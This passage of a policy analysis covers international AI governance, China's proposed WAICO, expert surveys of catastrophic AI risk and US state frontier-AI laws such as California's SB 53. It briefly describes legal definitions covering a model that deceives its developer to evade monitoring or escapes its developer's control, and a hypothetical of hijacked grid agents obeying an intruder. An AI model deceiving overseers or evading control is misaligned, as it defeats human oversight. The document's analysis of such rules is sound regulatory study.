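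The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, had little choice but to leave out defence, because its 1949 statute puts national defence outside its scope. The EU's treaties similarly leave national security to the member states, and the drafters of the AI Act added that international law was a more suitable framework for military AI. These reasons do not apply to the UN as a whole, which has dealt with weapons since its foundation, but its member governments chose to keep the scientific panel civilian.

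Governments discuss military AI in separate forums. Talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, began in 2014 under the UN convention on inhumane conventional weapons (Roberts et al.). The talks proceed by consensus, so one unwilling country can block a result. *Lowest Common Denominator* (Geith, 2026) finds that weaker states form coalitions to gain influence, which helps prevent the gradual exchange of concessions that negotiators usually expect under a consensus rule.

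Other forums move faster because their commitments are non-binding. The Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023, with more than 2,000 participants, and South Korea hosted the second. Around 80 countries sent delegations, according to Natorski. The United States separately promoted a political declaration on military AI, which had 47 supporters in 2023 and 58 by the end of 2024. The Dutch and South Korean governments later brought a resolution on military AI to the UN General Assembly.

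In *High vs. Low AGI*, Max (2025) expects this division to deepen, with companies and regulators cooperating on standards for commercial AI, governments developing military systems in secret, and countries fighting over which category a given technology belongs to. The paper is conceptual and doesn't test these predictions with data. The British and American institutes also complicate the division because they test commercial models for national-security agencies.

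### More than a hundred institutions

Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg coded more than a hundred international institutions for *The emerging regime complex for artificial intelligence* (2025). *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) summarises their results: no institution has authority over the rest, many cluster in Europe, and they differ little in what they do. Geith's earlier abstract, *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, proposed measuring scale, diversity, density and hierarchy, and used data from 2015 to 2024.

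Weak differences in function suggest duplication more than specialisation. In Simon's parable, Hora's watch worked because each piece was a different part of it, whereas a hundred bodies that publish similar principles are more like a hundred copies of one piece. Duplication can help if a country shut out of one forum can join another, but it does little to support the argument that separate bodies build expertise.

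Geith's doctoral thesis, summarised in Stockholm University's *Public Defense* (2026), draws on four studies. It finds that AI governance has varied participants, fragmented institutions and mostly non-binding rules. The thesis attributes these features to differences in what governments and other actors want, and to uncertainty about how AI will develop.

Natorski notes that institutions working on AI have multiplied, both because existing bodies such as the OECD and UNESCO added it to their work and because small groups of governments created new forums such as the AI summits. Most of these bodies consult companies and campaigners, but governments make the final decisions. During the Council of Europe's negotiations, for example, governments held the most sensitive stage behind closed doors at the request of the United States, which did not want to disclose countries' positions.

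### China's proposed organisation

In July 2025 Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) with its headquarters in Shanghai. WAICO was still being formed when Guey and colleagues wrote in June 2026, so they compared its stated design with 14 other institutions and texts.

They scored each one on how open its membership is, from 0 for a small club to 1 for a universal body. They also gave it 0, 0.5 or 1 for its emphasis on each of several principles, then added the scores for sovereignty, development and openness and subtracted those for rights and safety. The EU AI Act scored −2 on principles, while WAICO scored +2 and also got 1 for membership. The only other one in WAICO's corner of their chart was China's own 2023 initiative, a declaration with no organisation behind it.

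Guey and colleagues conclude that AI governance is gaining a second centre. Western-led bodies mostly emphasise rights and safety, and several admit only countries that share their values. None of the eight Western and like-minded cases in the study scored high on development, and six scored zero. WAICO, by contrast, would admit any sovereign state and concentrate on giving poorer countries access to AI.

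The evidence that this corner is empty is weaker than it looks. The index adds three principles and subtracts two, so a body that stressed all five equally would score +1 instead of zero. UNESCO has universal membership, and its recommendation scores +1. If a coder raised one of its scores by a single step, the recommendation would match China's initiative at +1.5. Guey and colleagues have published their data but have not yet tested whether other coders would agree with them.

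The 15 cases were also chosen to represent four political blocs, which makes blocs more likely to appear in the results. None of the cases is a military forum or a labour body. The ILO might have been hard to place in one bloc, since it has nearly universal membership and deals with both rights and development.

Their paper makes testable predictions that WAICO's members will come mostly from developing countries outside the Western clubs, that they will face no political test for entry, and that few will also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, which Western governments launched in 2020. The split is already visible at the UN, where Natorski describes two "groups of friends" on AI. The United States and Morocco lead one, with about 70 countries, and China and Zambia lead the other, with about 80.

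### Whether "safety" means the same thing everywhere

Countries may also fail to cooperate because they use the same words for different things. Guo and Zhang (2026) argue this about the European Union, the United States and China in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*. They study how governments have turned AI into a security issue, which political scientists call securitisation, and what officials then do about it. Guo and Zhang call the result "structural incommensurability". Governments can understand each other's policies, but each has built its procedures around a different object, so one country's approval of an AI system cannot replace another's.

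Guo and Zhang used official texts from 2023 to 2025. A program moved a window of 15 words through each set and recorded which terms appeared together. They then scored each pair by

ln[*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))] / −ln *p*(*x*, *y*),

where *p* is the share of windows that contain a term or a pair of terms. A score of 0 means that two terms meet as often as chance would produce, and 1 means that they always appear together.

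| | European Union | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most connected term | High risk | Risk | *Anquan* (safety or security) |
| Term closest to "safety" | Health (0.517) | Robustness (0.383) | Stability (0.242) |
| Windows containing that closest term | 975 | 15 | 135 |
| Windows it shares with "safety" | 715 | 14 | 128 |

They conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make reliable, and China as infrastructure to keep stable. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security", so Britain's decision to replace "safety" with "security" in its institute's name would be hard to express in Chinese without explanation.

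The high score for "safety" and "robustness" in the American texts seems to come from a single phrase, which is not enough to establish what a government means by safety. If the window moves one word at a time, as the counts suggest, each appearance of a word falls into 15 windows. "Robustness" is in exactly 15, so it seems to appear only once, right beside "safety". "Reliability", the second closest term, is also in 15 windows. The scores imply only about 2,000 American windows in total. Chance would put "safety" and "robustness" together in about two of these, so the 14 they share produce a high score.

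The European result is better supported, because "health" appears at least 65 times. European product law has long used "health and safety" as a stock phrase, which fits Guo and Zhang's view that the EU adapted its product rules to AI.

The study's American texts include President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, finds that American policy has since moved from its more market-driven approach towards asserting state influence. If a change of president can shift policy this way within two years, the American meaning of safety is less fixed than an account based on long-standing institutions would suggest.

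Different words and procedures can also achieve similar ends. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) describes a study that found this "functional equivalence" in 327 documents from four international groupings, including the African Union and the G20. To promote fairness, some Asia-Pacific countries let companies try out AI under supervision, Southeast Asian countries require safeguards in algorithms, and the African Union seeks more representative data. However, a shared aim does not show that the rules work equally well, and the documents included press releases. Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* similarly argues that governments can connect their rules without making them identical. For example, a company might reuse parts of a voluntary risk report to meet the EU's disclosure requirements.

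### Mandates, rivalry and meaning

Bureaucratic mandates best explain why the Council of Europe excludes defence. The rule is older than the field of AI, and no change in relations with China would remove it. Mandates also explain why AI at work usually goes to labour ministries, whose officials applied the duties they already had to AI.

Mandates explain the British decision on bias less well. Kyle's department dealt with bias before and after the change, so nothing in its mandate forced him to separate it from model testing. The timing suggests a political motive. Days earlier, at the Paris AI summit, 62 countries had signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, according to GIGA, a German research institute. Britain and the United States refused to sign. GIGA describes both governments as turning inward and prioritizing national security. The British government said the statement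 did not adequately address national security or give enough practical detail on global governance.

Geopolitical rivalry is clearest in CAISI's instructions to compare American systems with those of adversaries, and in China's effort to build its own organisation. It probably also helps explain why the UN panel stays out of military affairs, since powerful states are reluctant to let outside scientists examine their weapons. Roberts and colleagues offer an explanation that combines rivalry with weak international institutions and disagreement over priorities. This fits the record better than rivalry alone, because close allies also disagree.

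Guo and Zhang go too far in rejecting rivalry as an explanation. They argue that the three governments are not competing over a single thing, but American and Chinese companies sell similar models and want similar chips, whatever their regulators mean by safety. Differences in what governments mean by safety could still make it harder for them to accept each other's tests, even if they trusted each other completely.

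Those differences don't explain the military exclusions well, because the negotiators knew what they were leaving out. They also cannot explain the changes made by the British and US governments. The two share a language and made their changes within four months of each other, but one cited public confidence and the other complained of censorship.

None of the three accounts explains well why unions are missing from model testing. No treaty excludes them, they pose no threat to national security, and "job" means much the same in most countries. The institutes recruited people who knew about weapons, hacking and machine learning because ministers had asked about dangers in those areas. Apart from the AFL-CIO's place in the consortium, there is little sign that anyone asked for labour economists.

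## Which catastrophic AI risks the rules cover and which they miss

Governments have written too much about AI for anyone to find the gaps by reading it all, so the AI Risk Initiative at MIT and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University used a language model. They started from AGORA, CSET's archive of laws, bills, standards and other documents that deal directly with AI. For the MIT initiative's *AI Governance Map*, the model rated how well each document covers each of 24 risks. The April 2026 update includes more than 1,000 documents.

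| Covered by the most documents | Covered by the fewest documents |
| --- | --- |
| Security flaws in AI systems and attacks on them | AI welfare and rights |
| Governance failure | Multi-agent risks |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort |
| Loss of privacy | Power centralisation |
| Lack of transparency | Environmental harm |

Multi-agent risks arise when AI systems interact, for example when they collude or a fault spreads from one to the next. Power centralisation means that whoever owns the most powerful systems gains wealth and control at everyone else's expense.

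The researchers reject the result for "governance failure" because the language model did not understand the category well enough. It also tended to overstate how well documents covered the category when they contained governance language, which almost any law does. The place of environmental harm is slightly doubtful too, because the map's list gives it the number that the researchers' classification uses for the loss of a shared sense of reality.

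### What the map counts

CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents and chose Claude Sonnet 4.5. At 24 risks per document, that gave 144 ratings to compare, whereas the full map needs about 24,000. The MIT AI Risk Initiative is still validating the method and calls the patterns indicative.

Most of the documents are American, and most of those are federal. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, 43% of the documents written as binding law had been enacted, 46% were defunct, and the rest were still proposals. A bill that died in committee can count as much as the EU AI Act in the overall ranking, so the ranking reflects the topics American legislators wanted to write about at least as much as the rules anyone has to obey.

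The map also leaves out laws that apply to AI without mentioning it. If two companies used AI agents to fix prices, competition authorities could still prosecute them under existing law. Power centralisation and environmental harm may rank low partly because legislators think competition and pollution laws already deal with them. Counting AI documents cannot show whether the legislators are right.

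A smaller, single-author exercise, also from April 2026, tried to measure how strong the rules are by scoring 21 laws, declarations and company policies against 29 risks. A text got 0 for ignoring a risk, 1 for mentioning it, 2 for including measures against it and 3 for also providing enforcement. The average was 0.64, and only 2% of the scores were 3, nearly all of them for two EU laws. The safety policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind scored 2.3 on keeping advanced AI under control, while the EU AI Act scored 1.3. On economic risks, the two companies' policies scored 0.3 or less.

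An average of this kind penalises specialisation. Suppose each of 21 laws scored a perfect 3 on six of the 29 risks and 0 on the rest. Each would average only 0.62 (6 × 3 / 29), but together they could cover every risk four times over. It is more worrying that eleven of the 29 risks, including the loss of human skills and the lack of coordination in a crisis, scored close to zero in all 21 texts. However, all the scores are one person's judgement, and another reader could easily give a 2 where this one gave a 1.

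### What 272 experts expect

Gaps in the rules matter more if the neglected risks are serious. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about the same 24 risks between September and November 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. For each risk within their expertise, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

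An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or top-level harm in one of eight other areas. Top-level harms include several countries losing power and a global collapse of democracy. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as they were. In their estimates, five risks stayed above 10% even if governments and companies took practical and cost-effective measures.

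| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new measures | Chance with practical measures | Position on the map of documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | Neither top five nor bottom five |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | Neither top five nor bottom five |
| Environmental harm | Over 10% | 12% | Bottom five |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | Bottom five |
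| Inequality and unemployment | Over 10% | 11% | Neither top five nor bottom five |

Two of these five are also among the risks that the fewest documents cover. This overlap is weak evidence that legislators neglect the worst dangers, because two sets of five drawn at random from 24 risks would share at least two about 27% of the time. The case for a gap is stronger for power centralisation alone. When Saeri and colleagues asked all participants for their three greatest concerns, 23.5% named it, second only to weapons and cyberattacks.

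The survey's definition of catastrophe includes outcomes of very different sizes. American regulators often value preventing one death at around $10 million, which would make a million deaths equivalent to about $10 trillion, a hundred times the survey's financial threshold of $100 billion. Meta plans to spend more than that threshold, $130 billion, on AI chips and infrastructure this year. An expert who gave unemployment an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe may have been thinking of a large economic loss and no deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent.

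The probabilities of the 18 risks can't simply be combined into one overall figure, because the risks overlap. An attack with an AI-designed virus, for example, would count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. The researchers warn against combining the figures in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). Only if the risks were independent would a 10% chance of each by 2030 mean an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.9^18).

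The participants were specialists in AI risk, and some had volunteered. Such people often give higher probabilities to extreme events than forecasters with good track records do. About 79% of participants came from Europe or North America, and only 34 claimed expertise in environmental harm. The survey is good evidence that specialists worry about a wide range of dangers, including economic and political ones, but its percentages are much less reliable.

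### State laws on extreme risk

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers a much narrower range of dangers. It applies to "frontier models" trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have built, or started building, such a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

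The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a company's model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

- it gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
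- it carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

A blackout that killed 60 people could therefore count as a catastrophe in California. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, 60 deaths would rank only as "substantial", the middle of five levels. Under the definition used in Cambridge's 2019 mapping of all catastrophic risks, a catastrophe would require about 800 million deaths. People can therefore disagree about whether any law covers catastrophic risk and still be right by their own definitions.

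Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The company chooses its own thresholds for when a model has become dangerous. Before releasing a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and explain how far outsiders took part in them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The law protects employees who work on safety and report serious dangers.

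Companies must report critical safety incidents to the same office. These can be much smaller than a catastrophe, such as a loss of control that injures one person. Companies must also report when a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. These reports could alert the state to a problem before anybody dies.

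New York's version is the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the act uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and requires the same frameworks and transparency reports. The two laws differ mainly in how the state supervises companies. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that companies must report incidents to New York within 72 hours, and that a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules.

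Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) call it a significant step beyond the other two laws because companies must hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

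The EU AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the European Commission can add models trained with less computing power. The definition of systemic risk includes large-scale effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Developers of these models have to test them, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

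| Law | Harm that triggers its main duties | Time limit for reporting incidents | Outside check | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None required | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Supervision by a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
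| Illinois SB 315 | Closely follows California and New York | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Annual independent audit from 2028 | Fines, with a separate ceiling for later violations |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society | Without undue delay | The Commission can evaluate the model itself | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

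The EU could fine a company with annual revenue of $20 billion up to $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The three states rely mainly on publicity, reporting and fines, so a company could still release a model that poses a serious risk if it reported the risk honestly and followed its own framework.

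A company that builds an equally capable model with less computing power may fall outside the American laws, however dangerous the model is. California's legislators expected this problem, so from January 2027 the state's technology department must advise them every year on whether to change the definitions.

The federal government has acted mainly on security. TechTarget reports that the Trump administration issued an executive order on companies voluntarily giving the government early access to advanced models. The order followed reports that an Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws at unprecedented speed. If Congress passes its own law on frontier AI, that law could extend California's protections to other states or weaken them, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

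### What the narrow laws achieved

California, New York and Illinois adopted similar rules within ten months. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the regulatory model they now share. The legislators had a short list of dangers and a few companies to regulate, much as the negotiators of the Montreal Protocol had a short list of chemicals and a few manufacturers. A bill that also dealt with discrimination, copyright and layoffs would have given more industries a reason to fight it.

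The specialists also brought knowledge that a broader campaign might have lacked. An ordinary consumer law probably wouldn't have included the rule about models that deceive their developers, because few people outside AI safety had considered the problem. The rule excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it. Without that exception, the companies that tested most thoroughly for deception would have had the most incidents to report.

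Each state could then improve on the previous state's law. New York shortened the reporting deadline and Illinois added auditors, just as the ozone treaty's members kept adding chemicals to their list. Illinois's SB 315 might have been much harder to write if the state had needed to write its own definitions first.

But SB 53 may have passed partly because it required so little. According to its preamble, the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. The law usefully made this compulsory and standardised some of the reporting, but it did not require companies to meet any particular level of safety. A broad law with equally mild duties might have passed too. Nobody can test this directly, and the map of documents does not help because it does not show why 46% of the binding texts failed.

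TechTarget suggests that security-related risks also receive attention because they fit existing institutions. An attack has a victim and an agency whose job is to respond, whereas unfair hiring or a shift of power towards a few companies comes from many decisions, often with no clear owner. If this is right, the safety community succeeded partly because its concerns resemble threats that governments already handle, and campaigners for better working conditions could not copy that success just by writing a narrower bill.

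SB 53 does bring in some other concerns. It sets up a consortium of 14 members to plan a public computing cluster, with three seats for labour organisations and three for groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates. These members advise on the cluster, including how it should use public-sector workers, but have no role in deciding which AI risks count as catastrophic. The consortium needs a separate budget decision before it can start, and it will dissolve once it has reported.

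### Harms that build up slowly

California's $1 billion damage threshold applies only to a "single incident," so it excludes damage that adds up across separate events. If a model carried out 40 unrelated thefts of $50 million each, the total would be $2 billion, but no single theft would come close to the threshold. The law also wouldn't cover a slow loss of jobs or trust, even if the eventual damage were much greater than $1 billion.

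Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who also worked on the studies of the safety and ethics communities, gave the best-known account of why this might be dangerous. She distinguishes decisive risks, in which an advanced AI system causes a sudden catastrophe, from accumulative ones, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, insecure software, surveillance and economic disruption gradually weaken a society. The society keeps functioning but becomes less able to recover from shocks, until it collapses after an event it could once have survived.

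On this view, many of the harms that AI ethics researchers study contribute to existential risk. A regulator who examined each harm separately might correctly find that none was catastrophic and still miss the risk they pose together.

Saeri and colleagues cite a related argument that power is spread widely today because economies, governments and cultures need people's labour, thinking and consent. If AI replaces these, strikes and votes may lose some of their force. A safety team cannot prevent this by testing a model, because the model may be working as its developer intended. Saeri and colleagues think such problems belong to competition policy, labour protections and government institutions.

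Kasirzadeh's account is a conceptual argument, and nobody has shown that AI harms are accumulating towards a collapse. Societies also recover from harms as people learn to recognise fraud, companies repair software and workers find new jobs. The argument gives regulators little guidance about where to start, because almost any harm could weaken society a little. To be useful, it needs evidence about which harms make each other worse, and by how much.

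The single-incident rule also has a practical defence. A company needs to know when it has broken the law, and a prosecutor needs an event with a date and a cause. A charge of "contributing to the decline of public trust" would be almost impossible to prove against one developer.

That is a good reason to leave slow harms out of SB 53, but not out of the law altogether. Regulators can control gradual damage by capping the total amount. The Montreal Protocol, for example, capped each country's yearly consumption of CFCs without requiring proof that any one spray can had caused a catastrophe. A similar rule for AI would need a measurable quantity to cap, such as the share of a region's hospitals that depend on one model.

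The EU's definition of systemic risk can cover more slow harms because it includes effects on society as a whole. But the voluntary code of practice that developers can use to comply focuses on four risks that they must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Although developers are also supposed to look for other systemic risks, a company has little reason to search hard for evidence that its product is damaging the job market.

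### A hypothetical blackout

Suppose a Californian power company has 90 control-room operators and replaces 72 of them with AI agents over three years. The remaining 18 mostly approve what the agents recommend and rarely run the grid themselves, so their skills fade. Attackers then break into the control system during a heatwave and shut down the agents and part of the grid. The staff need six days to restore power, and more than 50 people die.

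| Step | Rules most likely to apply | Who would act | What they could miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents replace operators | Notice of mass layoffs; union contracts; certification of operators | Courts, the union and the grid regulator | Cuts spread over several years |
| Manual skills fade | Standards for operator training | The grid regulator | Qualified staff with little recent practice |
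| Attackers break in | Cybersecurity standards for the grid; SB 53 in some cases | The grid regulator, CISA and the FBI | The loss of staff who could have limited the damage |
| The blackout lasts six days | Restoration and emergency plans | The power company and the state's emergency office | Plans that assume experienced operators |

American employers usually have to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, which generally means at least 50 jobs at one site within a short period. The rule would normally cover dismissing all 72 operators at once, but not dismissing 24 a year. Even if it applied, no one would have to consider the effect on the grid, because the notice is meant to give workers and local officials time to prepare.

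The grid regulator, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), is better placed to notice. Its mandatory standards, set under federal supervision, require certified operators in important control posts and regular training in restoring power after a blackout, so the company could not simply empty its control room. But an inspector who found 18 people with valid certificates and complete training records might not ask how long it had been since any of them ran the grid without AI.

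A list of AI laws would probably leave out NERC's standards, because they apply to power companies whether or not the companies use AI. Yet these older, more specialised rules do more than SB 53 to prevent a power grid disaster.

Whether SB 53 applies depends on the attackers' methods. If they let a frontier model break in with no meaningful human oversight, the incident could fit the law's definition. If they used ordinary malware and directed every step themselves, it would not, even though the company's dependence on AI made the blackout last so long. If they hijacked the company's own agents, lawyers could argue over whether a model that obeys an intruder has evaded its user's control.

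The duties would also fall on the model's developer, although the power company decided to dismiss the operators. The developer's regular reports to the Office of Emergency Services cover its internal use of its models, so they would not mention the control room. An audit in Illinois would not cover the control room either, because it checks the developer's compliance and not how its customers run their businesses.

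EU rules would cover more of the second step. The AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity. Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, the power company will have to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. That could lead an inspector to ask whether the staff can still do the job without the agents, though the Act does not set a minimum number of operators.

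The danger comes mostly from the interaction of these steps. If the chance of a successful attack is 2% a year and the full staff could have restored power in six hours, the expected blackout time was 0.12 hours a year (0.02 × 6). With 18 inexperienced operators and a six-day recovery, it is 2.88 hours (0.02 × 144), 24 times as much. A cybersecurity agency that tracked only the chance of an attack would see no change, and a labour ministry would see 72 lost jobs.

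Ranking risks one at a time has the same weakness. Overreliance on AI came 20th of the survey's 24 risks for severity, but eighth when all the experts named their main concerns. In this example, overreliance doesn't cause the blackout by itself, but it extends it from an evening to most of a week.

California's Office of Emergency Services might be able to connect these risks, because it receives the incident reports under SB 53 and coordinates the state's response to disasters. But the reports would reach it after the attack, and the law doesn't require it to look for companies that can no longer work without AI.

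A fairly simple annual test would reveal the problem before anyone attacked the grid. The company could switch off the agents in a realistic simulator and have the remaining staff restore power. If they took six days, the regulator could order more training or more operators. NERC could propose the test as an ordinary reliability standard, without waiting for a new AI law.

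## Coalitions and common institutions for AI

A test that required a power company's staff to restart the grid without AI could appeal to a union, a safety researcher and a cybersecurity agency, each for a different reason. People who worried about the world's problems in the 1970s had fewer chances to unite behind a single measure, because whaling fleets, missile builders and fertiliser factories were separate industries, and a rule for one had little effect on the others.

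Many concerns about AI lead back to the same few companies. One general-purpose model can rank job applicants, write malicious software and do the work of a customer-service team. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, in *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), points out that a few firms control the main chokepoints, including computing power, cloud services and the development of advanced models. A government that regulates one of these chokepoints can affect almost every use of AI at once.

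### How one measure can serve several groups

Liability rules, audits and licensing could each give something to all four communities. These are examples of what each might want from them.

| Measure | AI safety | AI ethics | Cybersecurity | Labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liability | Severe failures cost the developer money | People can sue over discrimination | Makers pay for insecure products | Employers cannot blame software for an unlawful dismissal |
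| Independent audits | Tests for deception and loss of control | Tests for bias | Checks on who can get into a system | Checks on how a system monitors and ranks staff |
| Licensing before release | A regulator can hold back a dangerous model | Limits on use in hiring or policing | Minimum protection against theft | Early warning of which jobs a model could replace |

Each group would still have to get its own concern written into the law. The audits in Illinois, for example, check compliance with a law on catastrophic risk and do not address biased hiring. Some harms also come from outside the large AI companies. An employer can discriminate with a simple scoring formula, and a licensing system for advanced models would not cover that formula.

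Groups that support the same measure may also split during bargaining because they rank the risks differently. Suppose a company offers to accept safety audits if legislators protect it from discrimination lawsuits. A safety group that values the audits at 10 and the right to sue at 2 gains 8 from this deal. An ethics group that values the audits at 2 and the right to sue at 10 loses 8, even if both groups signed the same letter asking for audits and liability. The safety group might still reject the deal if it expected to need the ethics group's help with the next bill.

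### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on the reason

Researchers were arguing for cooperation between the safety and ethics communities well before the public quarrel of 2023, though they usually spoke then of "long-term" and "near-term" concerns. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued that each side had practical reasons to take the other's work seriously. Policies and research directions chosen for today's systems could affect how well society copes with much more advanced ones, and people working on privacy or bias could use the long-term researchers' forecasts and contingency plans.

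Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, thought the labels themselves caused some of the trouble. Writers were using them for four different choices:

- whether to study current AI or much more advanced AI;
- whether to study immediate or distant effects on society;
- whether to work on well-understood or speculative problems;
- whether to work on problems of any size or mainly on extreme ones.

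People can combine these choices in many ways. For example, someone might study how today's software, which uses large amounts of data, is changing expectations of privacy, with effects that could last for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that researchers were neglecting such questions because these fitted neither camp.

The labels also led people to talk past each other. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni rejected the idea that superhuman AI threatened humanity, citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. But Nick Bostrom's argument for the threat did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think they disagreed more about how important and tractable it was to work on the problem already. Clearer terms can expose such a disagreement but cannot settle it, and they would not change the mind of someone who believes on principle that the worst-off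 people alive today come first.

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas accepted that such disagreements might last. In *Bridging the Gap*, they borrowed an idea from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support a particular policy and set aside their reasons for it. This makes sense when a theoretical dispute is unlikely to be settled soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a well-known example. For AI, they suggested rules on publishing research that others could misuse. One person might fear new tools for fraud and another the open release of a very advanced system, but both could support the same rule.

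Stix and Maas supported their case with examples from three older technologies. A public quarrel between two scientists in 2003 gave people a crude picture of nanotechnology and may have weakened that field's influence on policy. Biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 to set common standards for altering DNA did better. So did the scientists who opposed anti-missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s. They agreed on concrete goals, built relationships with officials and kept in touch with Soviet colleagues, which helped lead to one of the missile treaties that the superpowers signed just before the Stockholm conference. But those scientists were a specialised community focused on one kind of weapon, so their success is better evidence for agreement within a field than for coalitions between fields.

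Joint agendas can also blur priorities. A safety group might most want a halt to the largest training runs, while an ethics group most wants to stop the police using facial recognition. If both rank labels on AI-generated images ninth, labels may still top the joint agenda because nobody objects to them.

Stix and Maas saw some of this danger. They warned that a careless agreement might settle on principles too vague to commit anyone to anything, such as "responsible AI development", and that a hasty one might end a discussion that would have produced a better policy. They also expected such agreements to be temporary and possibly brittle. They proposed that groups agree only on specific policies and keep their own projects. This is sensible, but time spent on a joint policy still leaves campaigners less time for those projects.

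None of these three papers tested whether cooperation works. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh later found that about 95% of papers in the two fields still barely engaged with the other field, so the appeals do not seem to have changed most research. Incompletely theorized agreements are more likely in politics, because a coalition only has to agree on how to vote.

### The campaign against a moratorium on state AI laws

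In 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into President Trump's large tax and spending bill. Under the Senate version, states that enforced their AI laws instead risked losing their share of a $42 billion programme to expand broadband.

Forty-three states had enacted 131 AI regulations since 2016, according to a Stanford count cited by The Markup (2025). The proposed moratorium on state AI rules threatened 20 laws and 30 proposals in California alone. Microsoft, Meta and two of Trump's technology advisers supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Companies understandably complained about complying with so many different rules, but the moratorium would have suspended the state rules without replacing them with a national one.

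On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on state AI regulation from the budget reconciliation bill. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* lists 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress among the moratorium's opponents. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* adds the right-wing House Freedom Caucus and more than 140 civil society groups organised by the non-profit Demand Progress. The Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation ban left out of Trump agenda law* gives much of the credit for the removal to labour groups, state officials and children's privacy advocates.

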